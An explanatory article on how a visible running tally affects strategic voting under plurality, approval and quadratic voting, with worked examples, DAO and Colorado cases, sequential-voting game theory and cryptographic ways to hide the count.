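# Strategic voting on interim results, and cryptographic protocols that hide the running tally

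## What are interim results, quadratic voting and sealed ballots?

An interim result, or running tally, is the vote count while voting is still open. Most public elections hide it from voters until the polls close. Many online polls and almost all votes on blockchains show it to anyone, so late voters can use it to decide how to vote. Economists and political scientists study what late voters gain from this, and cryptographers design ways to hide the count until voting ends.

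Suppose thirty households share a courtyard and have money for one improvement: a playground, a garden or a bicycle shed. Each household has one vote, the option with the most votes wins, and a draw of lots settles any tie. Voting runs from Monday to Sunday, and the caretaker keeps a running count on a public noticeboard. The first household votes on Monday, when every option has zero votes. It likes the playground best and the shed least, and it votes for the playground because it has no particular reason to do otherwise.

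By Sunday evening the count stands at 12 for the shed, 12 for the garden and 5 for the playground. One household has yet to vote, and it too prefers the playground, then the garden, then the shed. A vote for the playground would leave the shed and the garden tied, and the draw would give each an even chance. A vote for the garden would make it win 13 to 12, so the household votes for its second choice.

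The two households wanted the same thing and differed only in the day they voted, yet they cast different ballots. The Sunday household is a late voter, meaning one who can see at least part of the running tally before voting. Its vote is pivotal, because it changes the outcome, and a vote for the garden is its best reply, the ballot that serves it best given how the others voted. If the noticeboard had been blank, the household would have had to rely on gossip and guesswork. The public count did not obviously leave the courtyard worse off, since the draw might have produced the shed, but it did give the household that voted last an advantage over the one that voted first.

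Some real votes show interim results. In August 2026, residents of one Albuquerque council district, some as young as 11, could vote on how to spend $1.7 million of city money. A photograph in Frederick (2026), *Albuquerque District 6 voters can weigh in on how to spend $1.7M*, shows residents looking over the "live voting tally".

### Strategic voting

The Sunday household preferred the playground but voted as if it preferred the garden. This is strategic voting, which *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) defined as a voter securing a preferred outcome "through misrepresentation of his preferences".

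Gibbard proved that any voting rule in which chance plays no part will sometimes reward strategic voting, unless one person always dictates the result or no more than two results are possible. Apart from these two exceptions, such a rule always leaves some voter, with some set of preferences, without a dominant strategy, meaning a single ballot that does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other voters do. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the option one prefers is a dominant strategy because it can never help the other, but that guarantee disappears when a third option is added.

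The best ballot would still depend on the count if the courtyard switched to approval voting, in which each household may approve as many options as it likes and the option with the most approvals wins. If the garden and the shed are tied for the lead, the Sunday household should approve both the playground and the garden, which breaks the tie in the garden's favour. If the playground and the garden are tied for the lead, it should approve only the playground, because approving both would leave the tie in place. Both ballots are consistent with the household's ranking, but the household needs some idea of the count to choose the right one.

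Rules that use chance can remove the incentive to vote strategically. If the caretaker picks the winner by drawing one ballot at random, every household should name its true favourite, because its ballot has an effect only if it is drawn, and it then determines the result by itself. However, few groups would want to decide much this way.

Gibbard's theorem establishes that such situations exist under every non-trivial rule, but it doesn't measure how often they arise or how much a voter can gain in them. Whenever a voter's best ballot depends on other people's ballots, information about those ballots is valuable. In ordinary elections, opinion polls provide rough information of this kind. A running tally is usually better than a poll because it records votes rather than intentions, and it becomes more useful as fewer votes remain to be cast.

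### Quadratic voting

In the courtyard, a household could choose only which option to support. Quadratic voting (QV) also lets a voter choose how many votes to cast, with v votes on one issue costing v squared.

| Votes on one issue | Total cost | Cost of the last vote added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 9 | 81 | 17 |

Quadratic voting is meant to let people show how much they care as well as which side they are on. In the standard analysis, *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2018), the mathematician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl explain that charging the square of the number of votes has the special property that voters who all think an extra vote equally likely to matter will buy votes in proportion to how much they care. They credit earlier economists, including Theodore Groves and John Ledyard, with first proposing quadratic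 prices for collective decisions.

QV comes in two forms. In the original form, voters decide between two alternatives and pay for their votes with money, which the organisers then divide equally among all the voters. *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, by the cryptographers Park and Rivest, describes this refund rule. Suppose Ana buys three votes in favour of a proposal for $9, while Ben and Carla each buy one vote against it for $1. The proposal passes by three votes to two. The organisers collect $11 and return about $3.67 to each voter. Ana is about $5.33 poorer, while Ben and Carla, who lost the vote, are each about $2.67 richer.

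In the other form, nobody pays money. Each voter receives the same budget of credits, which are worthless outside the vote, and spreads them over several issues. Casting another vote on one issue leaves a voter with less influence over the rest. Organisers commonly hand out 99 or 100 credits, according to *Quadratic Voting* (2026), a guide from Gitcoin, which runs and promotes such votes. The total number of votes a voter can cast depends on how they spread their credits. With 99 credits, a voter could cast 15 votes by putting nine on a favourite issue for 81 credits, four on a second for 16, and one each on two more. The same voter could instead cast 99 votes by putting one on each of 99 issues.

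Most known uses of QV take the credit form. Democrats in the Colorado legislature began using it in 2019 to rank bills that compete for state money. The organisers of Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a yearly contest for civic technology projects, use it to pick winners. City councillors in Nashville have tried it on their budget, and in 2023 a New York council member opened an online QV poll to a whole Harlem constituency, as RadicalxChange reports in *Quadratic Voting in New York City*.

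Colorado adopted QV for practical reasons. In 2018 each Democratic representative had received 15 votes to cast for 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with about the same support, according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*. QV produced an ordered list. RadicalxChange is a nonprofit that promotes QV and helped to build the system, so it is an interested party, but the result is plausible because a legislator who can put nine votes on one bill and one on another gives more information than a legislator who can only tick both.

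### Sealed ballots

The Colorado poll also provided both ballot privacy, meaning that nobody outside the system could link a legislator to a ballot, and running-tally privacy, meaning that legislators did not learn the count while they were voting. Each Democrat received a private link and 99 credits to spend on bills, of which there were 140 in 2023, according to *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) by KUNC, a Colorado public radio station. Hansen, by then a state senator, told the station that the blind format produced an "unvarnished, uninfluenced version" of what members wanted to fund.

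According to the Denver District Court's *Order Re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), RadicalxChange added up the votes only after the poll had closed, emailed the totals to the legislature and destroyed the individual score sheets. The order ended this arrangement. The judge found QV itself lawful, but ruled that the secrecy of individual ballots broke the state's open meetings law because citizens could not learn how their representatives had voted. That April the Democrats ran a survey with names attached. Members received their links on a Friday and the public saw everyone's choices the following Tuesday, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). A group can thus give up ballot privacy and still publish nothing until voting is over.

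In the original Colorado system, one organisation held every ballot. Legislators had to trust it not to look at the count early, or at least not to share it. There is no sign that it did either, but a vote with higher stakes would need a stronger safeguard than trust in a single vendor.

Park and Rivest describe a better system using a physical analogy. A voter pays v squared in cash for a block of wax of mass v, and drops the block into one of two opaque containers, one for each candidate. After voting ends, officials heat the containers until the wax in each has melted together, and only then open and weigh them to find each candidate's total. The running tally stays hidden because the containers are opaque, and individual votes stay hidden because nobody can recover the sizes of the original blocks from the melted wax.

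Cryptography can do similar work for votes over a network, and four tools recur in the designs:

- A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. It hides the vote inside, and the voter cannot change that vote before opening it.
- Public-key encryption lets anyone lock a message with a published key, while only the holder of a matching secret key can unlock it. The locking step includes fresh randomness, so two identical votes look different and an observer cannot identify a vote by encrypting each candidate's name and comparing.
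- A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A voter could use one to show that a sealed QV ballot stays within the 99 credits, without showing where the credits went.
- A public bulletin board is a record that everybody can read, such as a website that lists all the encrypted ballots. Voters can check that their own ballots are on it, and outsiders can check the count against it.

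These tools do different jobs. Encrypting the ballots, for example, does not determine who holds the secret key, and whoever holds it can read them early.

### Votes on a blockchain

Much recent interest in hidden tallies comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Token holders run a DAO by voting, usually with voting power in proportion to the tokens they hold. Its rules are written into smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, and these often control its money too. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) puts the treasuries of several leading DAOs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

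A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers copy and check. When a token holder votes on it, the ledger records the vote as a transaction, which the computers need to read to check the count. Unless the designers add some form of encryption or commitment, anyone else can also read each vote as soon as it arrives and add up the votes so far.

Many DAOs avoid the transaction fees by voting off the blockchain, most often on a platform called Snapshot. The technical reason for making votes public is weaker there, but the habit has carried over. Balietti and colleagues note that, by default, Snapshot displays individual votes and the running tally throughout the voting period. Their data set covers about 51 million votes on the platform between 2020 and 2023.

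*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, half of which voted on the blockchain and half on Snapshot. All but one showed a running tally and each vote as it came in. The exception, Illuvium, encrypts votes on Snapshot until voting ends and then reveals how each holder voted, much as Colorado's Democrats did with their named survey.

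Some of the others have adopted rules against "vote sniping", in which a large holder decides the result by voting at the last moment. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its required minimum of votes late. On the final day, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. These rules limit how a late voter can use the running count, but they keep it public.

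## When does seeing earlier votes change the best vote?

In a majority vote between two options, voting for the preferred one is a dominant strategy, so the last voter can ignore the running tally. This assumes that voting costs nothing, and that each voter has a fixed preference and cares only about which option wins.

Everyone who votes earlier also does best by voting sincerely, meaning for the option they like best. The second-to-last voter knows that the last one will vote by preference whatever the count, and so cannot influence that vote. The same argument applies to each earlier voter, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move to the first, backward induction. It produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which every voter's ballot is a best reply at every possible count.

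*Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion for people who may abstain and who find voting slightly burdensome. With two candidates, nobody votes against their own preference, and the candidate the majority prefers wins regardless of the order in which people vote.

The result fails if voters care about more than who wins, because they then have a reason to vote strategically even when there are only two options. Suppose A leads by six votes to two, and the last voter prefers B but also likes to have backed the winner. A vote for B can't change the outcome, so the voter may as well vote for A. *Sequential Voting with Externalities* (Alon, Babaioff and colleagues, 2012) studies voters of this kind, with the public "likes" on social networks in mind.

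### Three or more options

When there are three options, the last voter has a reason to look at the count even if only the result matters to them. Suppose the vote uses plurality, where the option with the most votes wins, and the last voter ranks C first, B second and A third. If A has 4 votes, B has 4 and C has 1, the voter should choose B, because C can't win and a vote for B breaks the tie with A. If A has 4 votes, B has 1 and C has 4, the voter should choose C.

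Hiding the count leaves this incentive in place but makes it harder to act on. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, analyses a plurality vote in which people who dislike the status quo must unite behind one of two challengers to defeat it. Each voter has only private, imperfect evidence of each challenger's support. In equilibrium, some vote strategically but coordination is only partial, because each voter has less reason to vote strategically when more of the others do.

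With three options, early voters can also gain from a public count, because their ballots change which vote is best for later voters. Desmedt and Elkind give an example in which three voters, here called Ana, Ben and Carla, vote in that order.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Each of them would rather have their second choice for certain than a draw among all three options or a draw between their first and last choices. If Ana votes for A and Ben for B, Carla can vote for C and cause a three-way draw, or vote for A and get her second choice. She will vote for A, which is Ben's last choice. Ben can predict this, so if Ana votes for A, he will vote for C. Carla will do the same, giving Ana her last choice. Ana's best move is therefore to vote for B. Ben will then vote for B too, and B will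 win.

Carla votes last and sees every earlier vote, but she gets the option she likes least because the outcome is already settled when her turn comes. Ana sees an empty tally, but she knows what the others want and that they will see her vote. If the three voters keep the same cycle but a different one starts, a different option wins.

In another of Desmedt and Elkind's examples, one of seven voters votes for the option he likes least. Three voters prefer A, the next two prefer B, and the last two prefer C with B as their second choice. One of A's supporters has abstained on purpose, because a third vote for A would have led the other four to vote for B. A therefore has two votes when B's supporters take their turn. If both vote for B, the last two voters will vote for C and create a three-way tie. If one of B's supporters votes for A instead, A has three votes and C can no longer catch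 up, so the last two voters have to vote for B to stop A from winning outright. The result is a tie between A and B, which B's supporters prefer to a three-way tie. C loses, although majorities prefer it to A and to B.

*Stackelberg Voting Games* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010) shows that bad outcomes are possible under many other rules. In these games, people vote in turn, see the earlier ballots and know the preferences of those still to vote. The main theorem covers every rule that guarantees victory to an option that most voters put first. Under any such rule, with five or more voters, there is some set of preferences for which backward induction leads to an option that almost everyone ranks last or second to last. That option would also lose a head-to-head majority vote against every rival but one.

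These are worst cases. To see what happens on average, Xia and Conitzer simulated sequential votes under plurality and under veto, a rule in which each voter names one option to vote against. More voters preferred the backward-induction winner to the sincere-voting winner than the reverse. Strategic voting in sequence can produce terrible results, but there is no general reason to expect it to do worse than sincere voting.

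### How much voters need to know

These predictions assume that voters know far more than they could learn from a noticeboard. *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (2013) spells out that in a Stackelberg voting game, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A running tally shows only the votes cast so far. Ana could not have worked out her best vote from a tally, because it would still have been empty when she voted.

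The best vote can also be very hard to calculate. A computer can manage it when there are few options, because the best vote depends only on how many votes each option has received, not on who cast them. Desmedt and Elkind give a method that uses this shortcut, but its running time grows steeply with the number of options, and in 2010 they suspected that no efficient general method exists.

Elkind (2026), in *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention*, has since proved that working out whether a given candidate wins is PSPACE-complete when voters may support only candidates near the top of their own ranking. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof, whose construction Elkind credits to the AI model Astra, turns a logical puzzle into an election. Each early voter makes one statement in the puzzle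 true by voting or false by abstaining. Some of these voters want all the puzzle's conditions to hold, and others want at least one to fail. The later voters then elect a single candidate if any condition fails, and produce a large tie if all the conditions hold. Anyone who could quickly predict the winner could therefore quickly solve the puzzle. Whether the problem is equally hard without the restriction on ballots is still open, though Elkind expects that it is.

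Voters in a real electorate of any size are unlikely to reason this way from the first ballot onwards. The last voter's problem is much easier, because they only need to look at the count and compare a few possible results. Strategic voting is therefore more plausible near the end of a vote than near the beginning.

Models of iterative voting require less of voters. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) describes the basic set-up, in which voters start with some set of ballots and may then change them, as members of a committee in one room might. In the simplest version, voters change their ballots one at a time. Each looks at the current count and switches if that would immediately improve the result for them, without considering how others might respond. The process stops when nobody wants to switch.

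Suppose the count is 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, and the supporters of A and B all rank C last. One of C's two supporters prefers B to A and switches to B, which then leads A by 5 to 4. The other prefers A to B and switches to A, which makes it 5 to 5. Nobody can gain by switching alone after that, so the vote ends in a draw between A and B, and C gets no votes even though two people like it best.

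*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* cites a 2010 proof that short-sighted switching of this kind, one voter at a time, always stops eventually, whatever the starting ballots. It can stop at a bad result. If everybody starts by voting for A, nobody switches even if they all prefer B, because no single switch would change the result.

When people can change their votes, an early ballot no longer commits the voter, and the running tally works more like a series of opinion polls. A deadline restores the advantage of voting late, because nobody can respond to the last change.

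### When voting has a cost

Voting yes can hurt a legislator even if they want the bill to pass. If the bill raises legislators' pay, for example, each member may want the money but prefer that colleagues take the blame from voters.

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark vote aloud in alphabetical order on a bill that needs two yes votes. Each gains 3 if the bill passes and loses 1 by voting yes. Backward induction starts with Clark, who votes last and knows how many yes votes have already been cast.

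| Yes votes before Clark | Clark's payoff from yes | Clark's payoff from no | Clark's best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | No |

Baker can predict all of this. If Adams has voted yes, Baker can vote no, and Clark will provide the second yes vote. The bill passes, and Baker gets 3 instead of 2. If Adams has voted no, Baker has to vote yes, because a second no vote would defeat the bill and leave everyone with nothing. Clark will then vote yes too, and Baker will get 2.

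The bill therefore passes whichever way Adams votes. If Adams votes yes, Baker votes no, Clark votes yes, and Adams gets 2. If Adams votes no, Baker and Clark both vote yes because the bill needs both their votes, and Adams gets 3. Adams therefore votes no.

Adams has the advantage here despite being the only one to vote without seeing earlier votes. By voting no in public, Adams shows that the bill now depends on the other two. Researchers have looked for this pattern in US Senate roll calls.

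If the three voted at the same moment, Adams would lose this advantage, but all three might be worse off because nothing would determine which two should vote yes. They could even all vote no, since a lone yes vote would lower that voter's payoff by 1 without changing the result.

Suppose instead that each votes yes with the same probability p. A yes vote matters only if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). For a legislator to be willing to vote either way, the expected benefit of a yes vote must equal its cost:

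3 × 2p(1 − p) = 1

This equation has two solutions, p ≈ 0.79 and p ≈ 0.21. At the higher value the bill passes about 88 per cent of the time, and each legislator gains 1.87 on average. At the lower value it passes only about 12 per cent of the time. In the open vote it always passes, and even Baker and Clark, who bear the cost, get 2 each. The visible count favours Adams, but it also removes the risk that the bill fails, which would hurt all three.

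When some voters oppose the majority, the order of voting affects how many people take the trouble to vote, and which ones. In Desmedt and Elkind's two-candidate model, each voter adds up the votes already cast for each candidate and that candidate's supporters still to come. The voter then votes only if their own candidate would tie or lose by one without their vote. The table shows what happens when three people prefer A and two prefer B.

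| Order in which the supporters vote | Who votes | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | The first supporter of A | 1–0 |
| A, A, A, B, B | All three supporters of A | 3–0 |
| B, B, A, A, A | The last supporter of A | 1–0 |

A wins every time, as the majority wants, but the final count is a poor guide to how much support A has. The burden falls on the earliest voter in the first order and on the latest voter in the third, so voting first is not always an advantage. Who bears the burden depends on whether earlier voters can rely on later ones to take it on.

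### When voters are unsure which option is better

So far every voter has known which option they prefer, but in many votes people want the same result and are unsure which option will achieve it. Suppose five members of a panel must choose between two contractors, North and South, by majority vote. They all want the better contractor and start with no reason to favour either. Each member checks references separately, and each check points to the better contractor 70 per cent of the time.

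The first two members vote for North, but the third has found evidence for South. If the earlier votes reflect what those members found, there are two pieces of evidence for North and one for South, which gives North a 70 per cent probability of being the better contractor. It seems the third member should also vote for North.

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, show why this may be a mistake. A third vote for North would settle the result. A vote for South would change the result only if the last two members also voted for South. If those two vote on their own evidence, both must have found evidence for South. The third member's vote therefore matters only when the evidence of the other four is evenly split. In that case the third member's own evidence should decide, so the third member should vote for South.

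A member voting at the same time as everyone else would reason in the same way. A vote matters only if the other four split two to two, so each member already votes as if that had happened. Seeing some of the other votes early does not change the case the voter has to consider. Dekel and Piccione prove this in general for votes between two options in which nobody starts out better informed than anyone else. Any equilibrium of the simultaneous vote in which everyone follows the same strategy and uses their own information is also an equilibrium when people vote in sequence, in any order.

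Both conditions matter. With three options, a vote can be pivotal in more than one way, and the running tally helps a voter judge which is likely. If some voters are better informed than others, it helps to know who voted for what. When the vote must be unanimous, however, Dekel and Piccione's result requires neither equal information nor identical strategies. A yes vote can matter only if everybody else votes yes, so each voter already reasons as if they all will, and the order of voting makes no difference.

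The theorem shows that people voting in sequence can keep using their own information, but they may also stop using it. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with collective preferences*, prove that it can also be an equilibrium for each person to vote as if only their own choice counted. When the two options start out equally likely to be right and everyone's evidence is equally reliable, people in this equilibrium follow their own evidence until one option leads by two votes, and then everyone votes for the leader.

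On the contractor panel, the third member would now expect the last two to vote for North whatever they had found. The third member would learn nothing from their votes, so can weigh only the first two votes against one private check, and North looks better. A vote for South would not change the result anyway. Ali and Kartik show that anyone who cares even slightly about having voted for the right option will then strictly prefer to join the herd.

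Herding reduces accuracy much more in a large electorate than in a small panel. In a five-member panel, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time if all members vote on their own evidence, and about 82 per cent if they herd. With 101 voters, independent voting picks the better contractor more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Herding voters are still right only about 84 per cent of the time, because the first two-vote lead decides the result and nearly everyone else's evidence goes unused.

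Each theorem shows that one pattern of behaviour is stable, but not that people will follow it. Ali and Kartik describe only one equilibrium of their model, and in the simplest voting case Dekel and Piccione's equilibrium also exists. Voters who expect others to keep using their own evidence have reason to do the same, while those who expect a herd have no reason to resist it. Only evidence about real voters can show which pattern is more common.

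In *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*, Callander (2007) assumes that voters also want to vote for the winner, which makes herding more likely. With infinitely many voters, there is an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to begin, though not always after the first one or two votes. Callander concludes that simultaneous voting is better in close races and sequential voting is better in lopsided ones, where the bandwagon helps.

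A run of matching votes is weak evidence of a herd. Dekel and Piccione describe equilibria in which the early voters use their own information and all the later voters vote the same way, whatever their own information. The later voters would have cast the same ballots without seeing any earlier votes, even though the pattern looks like herding.

Open voting can sometimes make better use of the evidence than any simultaneous vote. Dekel and Piccione give an example in which three people vote on a proposal that needs two yes votes and is worth adopting only if all three have good news about it. The first voter votes no on good news and yes on bad news. The other two understand this code, so after a yes they both vote no, and after a no they each vote on their own evidence. The proposal then passes only when all three have good news. A simultaneous vote could achieve this only if the voters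 talked briefly beforehand.

### Three effects of a visible count

Suppose a supporter of C sees that C is far behind and does not vote for it. The voter may have decided that so many people must have a good reason to prefer B, and so made what they believe is a better-informed choice. The voter may still think C is best but vote for B to keep A out, which is strategic misreporting. Or the voter may still prefer C but stay at home, which is a change in turnout. C loses a vote in each case, so the totals alone cannot distinguish between the three. Asking the voter afterwards which option they thought was best would help, because they would still say C in all but the first case.

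Whether to hide the count depends partly on how voters use it. If late voters are learning from early ones, hiding it removes useful evidence but also keeps a few early ballots from outweighing what everyone else knows. If they are misreporting their preferences, hiding it deprives them of the exact numbers, though they may still learn from polls and gossip that C is hopeless. If the count mainly affects turnout, hiding it would stop Adams from leaving Baker and Clark to pass a bill that all three want, but the bill might then fail.

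## Is quadratic voting more exposed to late voters than majority voting?

With two options, quadratic voting is more exposed to late voters than majority voting. Voters in a quadratic vote choose how many votes to buy based on how likely those votes are to matter, so seeing the interim count can change their choice. In a majority vote between two options, the best ballot is the same whether the race is close or lopsided. How much harm late voters do under quadratic voting depends on the size of the electorate, what the early voters expect, and whether people buy votes with money or credits.

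### Why the price is a square

Suppose the thirty households decide a single question, whether to build the playground, by QV with money. Let u be the amount, in dollars, that getting its way is worth to a household. Let p be the chance that one extra vote changes the result, and suppose p is the same for every vote the household might buy. Buying v votes then brings an expected benefit of upv and costs v², so the household should maximise

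upv − v²

One more vote adds up to the benefit (u times p) and about 2v to the cost. The household should keep buying until the two are equal, which gives

v = pu/2

With p = 0.1, a household that values the playground at $60 buys three votes in favour, and one that would pay $20 to prevent it buys one vote against. If all the households agree on p, each buys votes in proportion to how much it values the outcome, and the side with more at stake wins even if it has fewer members.

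Other pricing rules lack this property. If every vote cost the same, a household would buy either no votes or as many as it could afford. If v votes cost v cubed, a household that cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) credits Lalley and Weyl with the general result that, if voters agree on the chance that an extra vote matters, a pricing rule is optimal only if it is quadratic.

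The same formula can be reached from the harm that votes do to other people. If everyone has bought pu/2 votes, a lead of m votes stands for a net value of 2m/p, and a household that overturns the lead costs the others that much. The household doesn't know the lead. It knows only that each extra vote has a chance p of being the one that tips the result. The average harm from buying v votes is therefore

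∫₀ᵛ p × (2m/p) dm = v²

The price of the votes equals the average harm they do to everyone else. Five votes cost the household $25, and they cost the others an average of $25 over all the counts the household might be facing. The actual harm depends on the lead. With p = 0.1, it is zero if the five votes leave the result unchanged, $20 if they overturn a lead of one vote, and $80 if they overturn a lead of four.

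All this takes p as given, whereas in a real vote p depends on what everybody does. Lalley and Weyl work out the equilibrium for a large number of voters choosing between two options. Each voter knows their own value but not anyone else's. The values come independently from a single distribution that everybody knows, and there is a limit to how large they can be. Voters pay in money, may buy fractions of a vote and all buy at the same time. Lalley and Weyl also assume, mainly for mathematical convenience, that the result shifts gradually when the total is very close to a tie. (Their version of the formula is v = pu, because they count winning as +u and losing as −u, a difference of 2u.)

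They prove that the simple argument for QV is not quite right, because voters in equilibrium do not all face the same p. The differences are slight for most people but can be large for those with the most extreme values. Even so, they prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. But nobody in the model sees any votes before buying their own, so the theorem does not apply when the running count is public.

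Voters in the model also know what they want. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* finds that when voters are less sure, QV can do worse than linear voting, where the cost is proportional to the number of votes. QV's rising price per vote discourages the best-informed voters from buying enough votes to convey what they know. This finding concerns private information rather than the running tally, but it is another reason not to assume that QV is efficient in general.

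### One household that sees the count

Suppose 29 households have voted by the formula with p = 0.1, and the playground leads by 8 votes, which corresponds to a net value of $160. The last household lives beside the site and would pay $100 to keep the courtyard quiet.

If the count is hidden, this household buys 5 votes for $25 and loses by 3. If it can see the count, it buys 9 votes for $81 and wins by 1, which leaves it $19 better off than if it had bought nothing and let the playground go ahead. The other households lose $160 between them, so the group loses $60. That loss excludes the $81 because the organisers return the payments to the households.

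The count does not always lead to a worse decision:

| Playground's lead | Net value behind the lead | Last household's ballot, count hidden | Last household's ballot, count visible | Effect of seeing the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | $40 | 5 votes for $25, wins | 3 votes for $9, wins | Same result |
| 8 votes | $160 | 5 votes for $25, loses | 9 votes for $81, wins | Group loses $60 |
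| 12 votes | $240 | 5 votes for $25, loses | No votes, loses | Same result |

If the last voter's side is m votes behind, the voter's best reply is to buy just over m votes when m² is less than u, and otherwise to buy none. If their side is already ahead, the best reply is also to buy none. The ballot then shows how large the gap was but very little about how much the voter cares, which is what QV is supposed to measure.

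The last voter in a majority vote has only one vote, so they can only break or create a tie. Under QV, the last voter can overturn any lead smaller than the square root of u, and at p = 0.1 the decision is wrong whenever the lead is between 5 and 10 votes. This happens because the price of votes doesn't depend on the count. Nine votes always cost $81, which is fair on average, but the household buys them only when it knows they will do $160 of damage.

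A chance of 0.1 per vote is high and suits only a small group making a close decision. In a larger electorate, p is lower. Lalley and Weyl show that when the two sides are evenly matched on average, the number of votes a typical voter buys shrinks with the fourth root of the number of voters. With 10,000 times as many voters, each buys about a tenth as many votes. The typical lead still grows with the electorate, so a late voter can less often afford to overturn it. But each vote in the lead represents more money, so a reversal does more harm.

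The table shows how these balance out. Voters' values are spread evenly between $100 against and $100 in favour. One voter with $100 at stake votes last and sees the count, while everyone else buys votes without seeing it.

| Voters | p | Chance that the last voter overturns the result | Average loss to the other voters | Typical net value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.037 | 32% | $81 | $460 |
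| 10,000 | 0.012 | 12% | $98 | $4,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 4% | $100 | $46,000 |

The average loss settles at about $100, the amount the late voter has at stake. This follows from the integral above, because the late voter overturns every lead of up to √u votes, and the square of √u is u. A $100 loss is serious compared with the value of the decision in a group of 100 but hardly matters among a million voters, so one informed voter is mainly a problem for small electorates. A public tally, however, informs everyone, and early voters know this when they vote.

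### Buying enough votes to deter

A household with $100 at stake can't profitably overturn a lead of 10 votes, because the 11 votes it would need cost $121. The playground's supporters lead by 8, so they could protect the result by buying two more votes. If two households with three votes each bought a fourth, each would pay an extra $7.

The supporters may not manage this, because they would have to know that the opposing household exists and roughly how much it would pay. Each supporter would also rather leave the expense to somebody else, like the legislators who wanted a pay rise but hoped their colleagues would vote for it.

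When they do manage it, the result isn't always better. Suppose the playground is worth $4 to each of 20 households, $80 in all, and the last household would pay $100 to stop it. If everyone votes by the formula, the 20 buy a fifth of a vote each, and the last household's 5 votes beat their 4, as they should. But if each of the 20 buys half a vote, for 25 cents, overturning their 10-vote lead would cost more than $100. The last household gives up, and the 20 win for $5 in total, even though they have less at stake. None of them wants to hold back, because if one bought no votes, the lead would fall to 9.5, and the last household could overturn it for about $90.

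Political scientists have studied this kind of overbuying in lobbying. In *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), Groseclose and Snyder analyse two lobbies that pay legislators for their votes. One lobby makes its offers first, and the other sees them and gets a last chance to break up the coalition. The paper shows that the first lobby may save money by buying more votes than it needs.

Suppose two lobbies compete for votes in a legislature of seven. The legislators have no views of their own, and those the first lobby has not paid vote for the second. The second lobby would pay up to $12 to win. If the first lobby pays only four legislators, the second needs to win back just one, so the first has to offer each of the four $12. If the first lobby pays more than four, the second has to win back more of them, so the first can offer each one less.

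| Legislators paid by the first lobby | Number the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $12 | $48 |
| 5 | 2 | $6 | $30 |
| 6 | 3 | $4 | $24 |
| 7 | 4 | $3 | $21 |

The first lobby's cheapest safe majority here includes every legislator. If legislators start out opposed to that lobby, each extra one costs more to win over, and the cheapest coalition may be smaller. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority to be cheapest.

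People overbuy in this way, at least in a laboratory. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), volunteers played the two lobbies, and fixed rules determined how seven legislators voted. The first lobby bought supermajorities, as the theory predicts, and its behaviour mostly changed in the predicted direction when the experimenters altered the stakes or the legislators' preferences. The theory was less accurate about exactly how many legislators people would pay, and how much. It was less accurate still when both lobbies moved at once, though many of the patterns remained.

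The comparison with QV is only approximate. A lobby pays only for the votes it gets, whereas a QV voter pays even if their side loses. A lobby is also a single buyer, while the supporters of a playground have to coordinate. In both cases, one side has the last chance to attack, which makes a narrow lead unsafe.

Deterrence also occurs in Lalley and Weyl's model, even though everyone there buys votes at the same time. When one side of a large electorate is clearly favoured, voters can predict the total fairly well without seeing it. If opponents with extreme values expected a small lead, they would buy enough votes to overturn it. So if the result changes sharply enough around a tie, the favoured side's total settles at a level where the most extreme possible opponent would find overturning it only just worth the money. The chance that such an opponent exists and swings the result is small,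 and it is inversely proportional to the number of voters.

A public tally could still matter in a large lopsided vote, even though everybody can already guess the total. The favoured voters in this equilibrium buy votes mainly because an extreme opponent might appear. If they could watch the count, they could wait to see whether one did, and the lead that kept such opponents away might never build up.

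There appears to be no published equilibrium analysis of QV with a public running tally. The closest work is on all-pay auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but everybody pays their bid. A QV contest between two voters on opposite sides is such an auction, with votes as bids.

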